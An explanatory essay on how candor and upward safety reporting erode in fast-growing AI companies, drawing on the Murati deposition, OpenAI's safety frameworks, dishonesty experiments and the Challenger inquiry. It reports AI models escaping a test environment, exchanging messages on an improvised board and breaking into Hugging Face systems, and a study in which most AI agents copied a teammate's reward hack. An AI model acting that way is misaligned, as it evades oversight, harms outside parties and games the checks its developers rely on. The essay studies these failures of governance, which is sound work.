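# How candor erodes in fast-growing AI companies

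## What candor means in an AI company and how it might erode

Candor in an organization means not lying to people and also telling them, without being asked, what they need to know to make a decision. It matters at the companies that build the most capable AI models because they test their own products for danger and mostly decide for themselves whether to release them. Mira Murati, former chief technology officer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, testified under oath that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told her the legal department had excused a new model from the company's safety review. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and testified that, as she understood it, Altman's statement was not true.

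Techyes, in a copy of a report from The Verge, quotes Murati's words and her remark that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". The review in question was the responsibility of the Deployment Safety Board, which examined OpenAI's models before release. Murati's deposition came out in the spring of 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) recounts that Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports OpenAI's response that Musk mainly wanted to undermine a competitor to his own AI company.

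Candor requires more than not lying. When OpenAI's board removed Altman for a few days in November 2023, it said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", a phrase Field quotes in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. A director could say that of an executive who never said anything false but let the board find things out late, or only when it asked.

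The claim that small untruths at the top end in ignorance about danger has four links:

1. Leaders mislead people in small matters, such as whether a review is necessary.
2. Others learn that the company tolerates this, and copy it.
3. Staff find that reporting a problem costs them something or changes nothing, so they stop.
4. The people in charge decide about safety without the facts.

Researchers who study organizations have names for most of this. A slippery slope is the pattern in which a small breach makes the next, larger one easier. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, used the term normalization of deviance for the process by which a group comes to accept a departure from its own standard. The two overlap, but someone on a slippery slope may be well aware of cheating, while a group that has normalized a deviance thinks it is doing ordinary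 work. Organizational silence is a widespread habit among staff of withholding concerns about problems at work. One cause is retaliation, which means punishing someone for reporting, for example by dismissal, demotion or exclusion. Another is futility, the belief that speaking up won't change anything, which can keep staff silent even when nobody is punished.

Each link can hold while the others fail. A chief executive may shade the truth while engineers keep filing blunt reports, and staff may fall silent under an honest boss because their last three reports sat unanswered in a ticket queue. Finding misleading leaders and uninformed directors in the same company is therefore not enough to support the claim, which also needs some evidence that one problem came first and led to the next. Murati's account shows how the sequence can stop early, since she doubted what she had heard and asked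 a lawyer who would know. The worry is a company where people no longer bother to ask, or where the lawyer shades the answer too.

### The route from tester to regulator

Upward reporting is when staff pass information to managers, executives and the board. In an AI developer, it begins with the people who test a model. The rules for what happens next are usually in a safety framework, where the company publishes how it will test its models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. OpenAI has two of these frameworks. It describes the older one, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In the newer one, from May 2026, it explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union.

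The newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes most of the process. It covers severe harms, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Before release, testers run evaluations that measure proxies for dangerous abilities and compare the scores with preset levels that indicate tiers of risk. In cyberattack, for instance, a model reaches the top tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a score alone decides little. The company also weighs expert attempts to break the model before reaching what the framework calls "a holistic judgment".

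OpenAI (2025) describes its Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels and safeguards and makes recommendations to executives, who decide. Under the framework, the company must then write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This is a good rule in principle because someone has to state the assumption that might fail.

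OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, sits above the executives. It now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which says that its governance of safety practices extends across all of OpenAI, including the commercial company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its questions had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports this testimony and gives the company some credit for it. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude and OpenAI's closest rival, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market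 listing. Directors at both companies still depend on the information that reaches them.

A concern may eventually reach people outside the company. OpenAI's framework lists employee escalation among the ways the company may detect an incident. Staff then assess how serious it is, investigate, and determine whether the law requires a report to the authorities. Outside evaluators may also test a model. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that verifying safety rests largely with the companies themselves or with evaluators under contract to them. An employee who thinks this process has failed can bypass it by whistleblowing, which is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organization who can act on it.

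### Where it can stop

An episode from the summer of 2026 shows several of these weak points. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, a team at OpenAI noticed as early as May that software agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27 responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". An internal server crashed on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitoring that might have raised an alarm was not running on those tests. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

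A warning may never exist because nobody is measuring. If one does exist, people may not understand it, or they may understand part of it and rate it too low to pass on. The last of these is probably the most common way for a warning to get lost in any organization, and the hardest to blame on anyone. Higher up, a summary can omit doubts in the original report, or an executive can leave the matter off the board's agenda. Not For Private Gain says it does not know whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier containment failures. The group found no public evidence that the committee, which consists of part-time board members, has dedicated oversight staff. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

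A company's rules can also leave employees fewer ways to raise concerns. Not For Private Gain objects that the 2026 framework drops a provision of the Preparedness Framework that makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards suffice. OpenAI says the older document remains in force and goes beyond what the law requires. Employees need to know which framework governs a disputed release to know whom to tell.

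Outside the company, regulators and evaluators can act only on what a developer gives them, and a developer can comply formally without disclosing the most important information. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Serious problems persisted there even though everyone was following procedures.

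### Why growth could matter

Few organizations have grown as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023, OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February to 770 later in the year, and Anthropic grew from 85 to 300, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. Tetley (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees by March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. Anthropic had 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Its revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, almost three times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*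 (2026).

The most obvious effect of fast growth is that few employees remember how the company used to work. Even if all 300 people who worked at Anthropic in late 2023 had stayed, they would have made up less than 6 percent of its staff in September 2026. Willison (2025) notes that Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent just over a year at OpenAI while it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people, was in the top 30 percent by length of service by the end. Newcomers learn what is normal from the people they work with. If the company once stopped launches over odd test results, most of the people now running launches never saw it happen. Habits, good or bad, would spread quickly among so many newcomers, so the conduct of a few senior people might matter more in a company growing this fast than in an old one.

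Growth also adds layers of management, and warnings can get lost on the way up even if every manager is honest. As an invented example, suppose that every manager has seven direct reports, and that each manager between the bottom level and the chief executive passes on nine out of ten warnings, which seems generous. A company of 300 needs three levels below the chief executive, and a company of 5,300 needs five. In the smaller company, 81% of warnings from the bottom level would reach the chief executive, compared with about 66% in the larger one.

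Vaughan calls this kind of loss structural secrecy, meaning that division of labor, hierarchy and paperwork hide information without anyone intending it. AI companies also keep secrets deliberately. In Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI*, French-Owen calls the company "a very secretive place", where he could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. An engineer who can't see a neighboring team's test results can't tell when an executive has described them wrongly. Reorganization can also keep information from reaching the people who need it. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. Those groups may do the work as well or better,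 but for some time people will not know whom to contact.

Commercial incentives also discourage candor. A safety review takes days that a launch schedule may not allow, and rivals are close enough for those days to matter. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, OpenAI regained momentum while Anthropic's growth slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its competitors unless its AI becomes able to improve itself. Employee equity adds to the pressure, since a tester who holds stock stands to lose money from a warning that delays a product or frightens investors.

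Some financial incentives favor candor, however. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that many employees joined for its safety mission, and that morale could fall and people could leave if they feel the company is not living up to it. A company that depends on such people has a commercial reason to be honest with them. Growth can also bring full-time reviewers, written procedures and a lawyer to consult, which a firm of 85 people rarely has.

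AI companies mostly lack the quick correction that keeps people honest in other dangerous trades. A pilot who skips a safety check, for example, risks their own life. The gravest harms from AI are rare or still to come, and they would fall largely on people outside the company, so a false assurance about a model can go uncorrected for a long time.

### Explanations without deceit

Most of what would count as evidence for the four links has at least one innocent explanation, and the strongest is disorder. French-Owen wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly," in a passage that Dataconomy quotes, and he listed communication and reporting structures among the things that broke. The Hugging Face episode fits this explanation well, because even Not For Private Gain, a critic of the company, does not allege that anyone concealed the message board. Murati herself described OpenAI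 as "very complex".

Disorder and deceit should produce different patterns. In a disorganized company, good news gets lost about as often as bad, hiring and payroll suffer as much as safety, and people who ask questions get answers without getting into trouble. If the four-link claim is right, the losses mostly favor the launch or the leader, and people who ask questions start being left out of meetings. A fair test would follow favorable and unfavorable results along the same path and compare how many of each arrived, and when. A single case of a misinformed executive can't confirm or rule out the claim.

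Confidentiality is harder to separate from concealment because the two look alike to outsiders and sometimes to colleagues. Some confidentiality is clearly justified. OpenAI's framework notes that the development of nuclear weapons cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting, and the company should not publish a recipe for a pathogen to prove its openness. Legitimate secrecy meets two tests. First, it keeps information from competitors, thieves and colleagues who don't need it, while the people who must approve a release still see everything that bears on the decision. Second, it applies whether or not the information flatters the company. A non-disparagement agreement fails the second test because it forbids a person to criticize a company, even truthfully, but always allows praise.

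Honest disagreement about risk may account for a good share of the most bitter disputes. When the final finding is a holistic judgment, two candid people can read the same scores and reach different conclusions, and the one who loses the argument may well feel that nobody listened. When the people in charge learned of the objection matters more here than what they decided. If the objector's evidence reached them before they decided, and they can state it fairly and say why they discounted it, they disagreed. If they learned of it afterward, or someone who knew better had told them there was no objection, the four-link claim becomes more plausible. Memory and lawsuit testimony are poor evidence of who knew what and when. Dated messages and drafts are better, but they don't always clarify events. Murati's documents "mostly confuse her own story", according to Field's article on her deposition.

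## Experiments on whether small lies grow and spread

The claim that candor erodes from the top rests on two ideas that researchers can test in a laboratory. The first is that a person who gets away with a small lie will tell a bigger one next time. The second is that people who see someone else profit from a lie start lying too. Experiments have an advantage over company records because the experimenter decides what happens first. So far, they support the second idea somewhat better than the first. In recent years, however, a prominent paper on honesty turned out to contain fabricated data, and attempts to repeat several other studies failed. It therefore matters who ran each experiment and whether anyone else got the same result.

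### Whether one person's lies grow

The best-known experiment on escalation is *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, which Neil Garrett and colleagues published in 2016. Participants looked at pictures of glass jars holding £15 to £35 in pennies and advised a partner how much each jar contained. The partner was secretly working with the researchers. In one version of the task, exaggerating earned the participant money at the partner's expense. In others, it paid both of them or only the partner. In another version, accurate advice paid best for both, so the researchers used those answers as each person's sincere guess. They measured dishonesty as the difference, in pounds, between that guess and the advice the person gave in the other versions.

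Among the 55 people in the main analysis, lies grew over 60 rounds when they benefited the teller, but not when they benefited only the partner. The effect was small to medium by psychology's usual standards. In the 25 participants whose brains were scanned, activity in regions associated with emotion, mainly the amygdala, weakened as the lying went on. A larger drop on one round predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the next. *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) connects this to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's name for the ways people talk themselves out of feeling guilty.

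In the same experiment, people exaggerated by about £13 on average when both they and their partner gained, and by about £7 when the partner lost. This less famous result may matter more for companies, because a reassuring account of a new model is often a lie that serves both sides, since the person giving it and the person hearing it both want to launch.

The participants were young, with an average age of 23, and knew in advance that they would get no feedback, so nobody caught them lying or thanked them for honesty. The pattern may also depend on how participants are paid. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports a separate set of experiments in which dishonesty declined slightly over time, although this came from an exploratory analysis. One suggested reason is that Garrett's team paid for a single round chosen at random, while the other team paid for every correct one. If a detail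 like that can reverse the trend, lies do not grow under all conditions.

Reeck and Ariely tested whether some people eventually stop being honest altogether. In their pilot experiment, 36 students judged 100 times whether a box had more dots on its left or its right side. They earned half a cent for answering "left" and five cents for "right", whether or not they were correct. When the left side had more dots, students wrongly answered "right" 9% of the time in an unpaid round and 51% of the time when they were paid. Nineteen of the 36 reached a point after which they gave the profitable answer every time. They also sped up, from about 0.7 seconds per answer to 0.4, which Reeck and Ariely interpret as a sign that they had stopped deliberating.

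That is a plausible reading, but practice also makes people faster. The earliest switch by a student came on the third trial and the latest on the 89th. Someone who switches on the third trial has had little time to change gradually, and may just have worked out what the task pays for.

David Welsh and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of gradual escalation, because they compared gradual temptation with sudden temptation. They ran four experiments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. In one, which Big Think quotes the researchers describing, people solved problems for money, and some could cheat from the start. Half of that group cheated in the first round, for 25 cents a problem, and 60% cheated in the last, for $2.50. In another group, which had no chance to cheat until the last round, only about 30% cheated for the same $2.50.

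So earlier opportunities to cheat roughly doubled the cheating for the same reward. According to Reeck and Ariely's account of this work, people in the gradual condition also produced more excuses just before the final round, and a short writing exercise about outcomes they wanted to avoid reduced the effect. But people who had cheated twice without consequences had also learned that nobody was checking, which the sudden group had no way to find out. If they cheated more because they had learned it was safe, one visible check early on should remove most of the effect, but if their guilt had worn off, the check might come too late.

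Other experiments contradict the slippery-slope pattern. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, which covers four studies, reports that people were more likely to commit a serious act of corruption when the chance came all at once than when they had worked up to it through minor ones. PsyPost's *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up* (2017) compares this to "a steep cliff instead of a slippery slope". One possible reason is that people have to justify a single large breach only once, while a series of small ones makes them decide repeatedly whether to continue, and some of them stop.

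Together, these experiments make it reasonable to worry about a manager's lies when they are repeated, unchecked and profitable, but they give much less reason to think that a single white lie will lead to more.

### How a reviewer can miss a gradual change

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, studied the person who is supposed to catch a lie. Their first study had 76 participants, most of them students, who saw a picture of a jar containing about $10 and an estimate of its contents. To approve the estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, after which the estimates suddenly jumped to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical numbers,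 participants approved 52% of the estimates in the gradual group and 24% in the sudden one.

Greed doesn't explain those approvals very well. Approvers earned 4% of any estimate they accepted, but one time in ten a computer checked it and fined them $5 if it was too far off. Accepting a $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents, minus an average of 50 cents in fines. In a second study, 74 people went through the same process, then estimated the money themselves and were paid for accuracy. Those who had seen the estimates climb slowly guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for the others, which suggests that they partly believed the inflated numbers.

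Max Bazerman, one of the paper's two authors, no longer believes this result, which would otherwise be excellent evidence about how safety reviews fail. In February 2025 he wrote that a direct replication he took part in had not confirmed the result, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He posted this on Many Co-Authors, a website where people who published with Francesca Gino report who handled the data. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. None of this proves that anyone tampered with the data, and replications can also fail for innocent reasons. But others should stop relying on the paper now that one of its authors has disowned it.

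The arithmetic behind the idea still holds, because it doesn't depend on anyone's data. Suppose a reviewer accepts any figure up to 10% above the last one they accepted. If the first figure is 100 and each new one reaches the limit, the limit rises to 110, then 121, then about 133. After ten rounds it is 100 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 259, though no single step looked large. A company that starts by tolerating 100 dangerous answers per million test questions could in this way be tolerating about 259 ten releases later, even if its reviewers approved every release honestly.

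A reviewer who compared each figure with the original 100 would stop the climb in the second round, and this only requires keeping the first number on the form. The example assumes that someone pushes to the limit every time and that nobody ever tightens the standard, but real test results go down as well as up. Evidence on whether professionals review this way has to come from disaster inquiries and records of frauds such as WorldCom's, which involve people with more at stake than participants in an experiment with a jar of pennies.

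### Whether people copy each other's lies

Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi tested joint lying with a dice game in a study published in 2015. One player rolls a die in private and reports the number. A second player sees the report, rolls another die in private and reports that number. If the two reports match, each player receives that number in euros, and otherwise neither gets anything. Honest pairs should match one time in six, but the pairs in the experiment reported matches about 82% of the time. The researchers could not tell which individual reports were false, but chance alone would produce far fewer matches.

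The second player can produce all those matches alone by copying whatever the first player reports. The first player can also invite the lie by reporting a six round after round. Neither has to mention cheating. Weisel and Shalvi found that dishonesty was greatest when both players profited equally. The incentives are similar in a company where the person proposing a launch and the person reviewing it both own stock.

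Many researchers have since run games of this type. Margarita Leib and colleagues, including Weisel and Shalvi, pooled results from nearly 11,000 participants in a 2021 meta-analysis. They found that people lied more when their partners lied, and that lying increased as a game went on. This is probably the best laboratory evidence that lies spread and grow, because it combines samples from more than one team. People lied less when a third party would suffer for it, which is mildly encouraging for AI safety, although the third parties in the games were easier to picture than the possible victims of an unreleased model.

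Two players who split the money are equals, but the worry about AI companies concerns leaders. In *Do Leaders Affect Ethical Conduct?* (2017), Giovanna d'Adda and colleagues set up small simulated firms in the laboratory and assigned the leaders themselves, so that followers could not seek out a boss who suited them. Leaders could address their followers and influence their rewards, and they did affect how honestly followers behaved. This is about as direct as laboratory evidence of a leader's influence can be. But a leader who holds the role for an hour has no history with the group, so evidence of what staff learn from an executive over several years has to come from witnesses.

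People might also learn dishonesty from their workplace. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal tested this in 2014 with 128 employees of a large international bank. Each person tossed a coin ten times in private and could earn up to $20 for every winning toss they reported. Beforehand, some answered questions about their work at the bank and others about topics such as their television habits. Those asked about the bank reported wins on about 58% of tosses, compared with about 52% for the others, which is close to the 50% expected from honest reporting.

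The result made headlines as proof that banking culture corrupts people. Zoe Rahwan and colleagues later repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant increase in dishonesty. The original bank may have had an unusually bad culture, or the first result may have been partly luck. One bank is too little evidence to conclude that a whole industry, whether banking or AI, makes its employees dishonest. The original experiment also tested only the effect of reminding participants of their employer, and none of them saw a colleague cheat.

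AI agents readily copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Most agents still copied a cheat labeled "rejected". One model, Claude Opus 5.5, instead reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Part of the effect may be imitation of working code, since no correct answer could pass. The experiments tested AI agents, not company staff, who have careers and reputations to think of.

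### Fabricated data and failed replications

The scandal in this field centers on a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman, who claimed that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign an honesty statement at the top of the page instead of the bottom. Businesses and governments were interested because moving a signature costs almost nothing. In *When We're Wrong, It's Our Responsibility as Scientists to Say So*, Bazerman (2020) recounts that the team tried to reproduce the finding and refuted it instead.

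In 2021 the researchers who run the blog Data Colada showed that one study in the paper, about the mileage drivers reported to an insurance company, relied on fabricated data. The journal retracted the paper that year. In 2023 the same bloggers challenged the data in another of the paper's studies, which Gino had handled. Gow (2023) reran the analysis in *The Gino-Colada Affair* and found that the result was no longer statistically significant without six disputed rows out of 101.

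The Atlantic reports that the bloggers found discrepancies in four of Gino's papers and suspected that many more, "perhaps dozens", contained fake data. The four included the 2012 paper. Journals retracted the other three in 2023: *Evil Genius?*, on dishonesty and creativity, *The Moral Virtue of Authenticity*, and *Why Connect?*, on professional networking. An investigation at Harvard, where Gino was a professor, concluded that she had committed research misconduct, and the university revoked her tenure in May 2025. Gino denies falsifying data and has sued Harvard.

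Ariely, a behavioral economist at Duke University, had obtained the insurance data. He denies fabricating it and said in 2024 that Duke's investigation had found no evidence that he knowingly used false data.

Some of his other work has failed to replicate. In a 2008 experiment, Mazar, On Amir and Ariely asked people to recall the Ten Commandments before a test on which they could cheat, and reported that the reminder stopped the cheating. Verschuere, Meijer and Jim (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, combined 25 replications with 5,786 participants in all. In the main analysis, people who got the moral reminder claimed to have solved 0.11 more problems on average than people who got a neutral one, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from the original finding. A result like the original can appear without fraud, because small samples can produce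 false positives and journals prefer to publish positive results.

That preference may do more damage than the scandals, because it affects honest researchers too. The largest general meta-analysis of dishonesty experiments, by Philipp Gerlach and colleagues (2019), covers 558 experiments and 44,050 observations. They found signs of publication bias in almost every measure they used. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) examined 286 statistical tests from 99 articles in the same literature. It estimated that only about 38% of the significant results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly, with a plausible range of 26% to 49%. In 11 of the 61 articles with more than one test, the results were suspiciously uniform.

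Bartoš coded the tests alone and looked only at papers from before 2019, so his figure may make newer work look worse than it is. He also says the figure doesn't show that any particular study is wrong. He suggests trusting results with large samples, very low p-values (meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them) and open data. But Gino and Bazerman's main result had a p-value below 0.001 and still failed to replicate.

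Neither Gino nor Ariely was involved in several of the experiments on growing and spreading lies, including Welsh's work, the bribery studies, the dice game, the simulated firms and both bank experiments. Ariely helped design Garrett's jar experiment, but according to the paper's statement of contributions, Garrett collected the data and analyzed it with Tali Sharot. Reeck and Ariely have posted the data and code for their own three experiments on dots, so skeptics can check them. *Contagion and differentiation in unethical behavior* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2009) tested whether one visible cheat corrupts a group, which is almost exactly the question here. Because Gino and Ariely both worked on it, it is best left aside until an unrelated team gets the same result.

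### From small-stakes games to executives

The students in the dots experiment lied for less than five cents at a time, while an executive who misleads a board may stand to gain millions and risks a career and perhaps a lawsuit. Higher stakes could make lying more or less likely, because they raise both the temptation and the fear of exposure. Leib and colleagues found more joint lying when the payoffs were higher, and more in laboratories than in field studies. Of these experiments, the bankers' coin tosses, worth up to $200, come closest to testing professionals with something to gain, but that result did not hold at other banks.

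People who cheat in small games may also be dishonest at work. In a 2017 study in India, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found that government nurses who reported suspiciously high dice rolls were also more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. But the study concerns differences between people, so it doesn't show whether a person's candor erodes over time.

The biggest difference may be that participants in these games could rarely be challenged. Garrett's participants got no reaction to anything they said, and Weisel and Shalvi's rolled their dice in private. In a company, the person who hears a doubtful statement can go and ask, as Murati testified she did. The experiments are therefore most relevant to organizations where people have stopped checking. They are a poor guide to how long it takes an organization to reach that point, because a game lasts an hour and the same process in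 a company takes years.

The games also measure only false statements or the approval of them. Much of what matters for candor is whether people stay silent, as when a tester notices an odd result and decides that it isn't worth a meeting. None of these experiments includes a player who knows something that a boss would rather not hear.

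## What the Challenger and Columbia inquiries found about accepted risk

For more than eight years, engineers who worked on the space shuttle's booster rockets warned their superiors about the rockets' seals, and many of those warnings survive in dated memos. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. President Ronald Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) blames a leaking seal in one booster and describes in detail how NASA, the American space agency, had come to accept the problem. Diane Vaughan, who later studied the case for about ten years, concluded that hardly anyone had lied.

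### How NASA came to accept burned seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Putty was supposed to shield the rings from the burning fuel, and the second ring was supposed to hold if the first failed. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard allowed no damage to them.

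In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two protest memos for his branch chief to sign, one in 1978 and one in 1979, and the commission found no reply to either.

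On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a ring by 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next flight. A year later, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part that had no backup and would kill the crew if it failed. NASA's rules called for a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, about a week before a launch. Glynn Lunney, a manager involved in the waiver, later testified that he had still expected both rings to work most of the time.

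After a flight in February 1984 damaged rings in both boosters, Thiokol calculated that the erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches cut away. Based on that margin of about 5%, Marshall recorded that the erosion was no reason to delay future launches. By then, the discussion had shifted from why the rings were burning to how much burning they could take.

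One safety check was making the problem worse. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to look for leaks, and NASA raised the pressure so that the putty could not hide a faulty ring. The higher pressure left holes in the putty that let hot gas through. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88% as the pressure went from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. Engineers at both organizations knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure because they thought it was more important to be sure that the first ring worked, which was a defensible choice.

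The commission's flight-by-flight list shows ring damage on 2 of the first 9 shuttle flights and 12 of the next 15, or 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last. On two of those 14, the rings showed only signs of heat. One early flight's boosters sank, so nobody could inspect them.

The flight of January 1985 was the coldest yet, with the rings at 53°F. Black soot got past the first ring in two joints, and for the first time a second ring showed the effects of heat. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made such leaks more likely, that the next flight could behave the same way, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Marshall's project office heard an 18-page briefing that mentioned temperature, but the one-page chart that reached headquarters nine days later omitted it.

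In April 1985, a first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold that managers had to address before every flight, but he waived it six times in a row. At Thiokol, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in July that the company could lose a flight, and in October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report with the word "HELP!" In December another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although work on a repair was unfinished. When the commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, staff at Marshall marked the problem closed, which Mulloy testified was a mistake.

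### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least as warm as 53°F, the coldest they had flown. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and someone on the call objected that the rings had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule the night before a flight, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April.

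Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, another engineer, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation. Lund later said that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed with the new recommendation.

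Part of the proof they lacked was in their own files. That night they had looked only at flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern by temperature. Nobody had concealed the data, but nobody had compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones until the commission did. It found that all four flights at 63°F or colder had damage in the joints between the main segments, the kind that failed on Challenger, compared with three of the twenty flights at 66°F or warmer.

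Four senior officials, including the launch director and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, testified that they never heard about Thiokol's objections. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by phone at about 11:30 that night to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but did not mention the seals. This was a clear failure of candor, even though nobody on the call had to say anything false. Mulloy told the commission that the seals were a matter for his own level of management, which had settled it.

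### One in a hundred or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost. He reported their estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. They ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' estimate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

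NASA lost two shuttles in the program's first 113 flights. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of that would have been less than one in a million.

Feynman also objected to how officials reasoned from past flights. Because the damage had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, they claimed a safety factor of three. He compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked. Each safe return made the next launch look safer, which he likened to Russian roulette. Twenty-four safe flights in a row are weak evidence that a fault is harmless. If the true risk of disaster were 1% per flight, a run that long would happen 79% of the time, and even at 5% it would happen 29% of the time.

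He offered two explanations for the managers' figure and did not choose between them. They may have exaggerated to keep government funding, or they may have believed the figure, which would mean they were hardly communicating with their own engineers.

### Vaughan's case against deceit

Vaughan was looking for an organization that broke its own rules under pressure, and NASA at first seemed to be one, run by "amoral, calculating managers", as she told Columbia Magazine for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Then she read the original documents and found that the supposed violations were consistent with NASA's rules, she told an interviewer for Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. For example, the word "waiver" suggested to commission members that managers were brushing requirements aside, but at NASA a waiver was a formal procedure.

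Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the concept of the normalization of deviance and describes a cycle that NASA repeated for years. A sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers studied it, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each time, people compared the damage with what they had accepted last time, not with the original standard, which allowed no damage. Three causes kept the cycle going.

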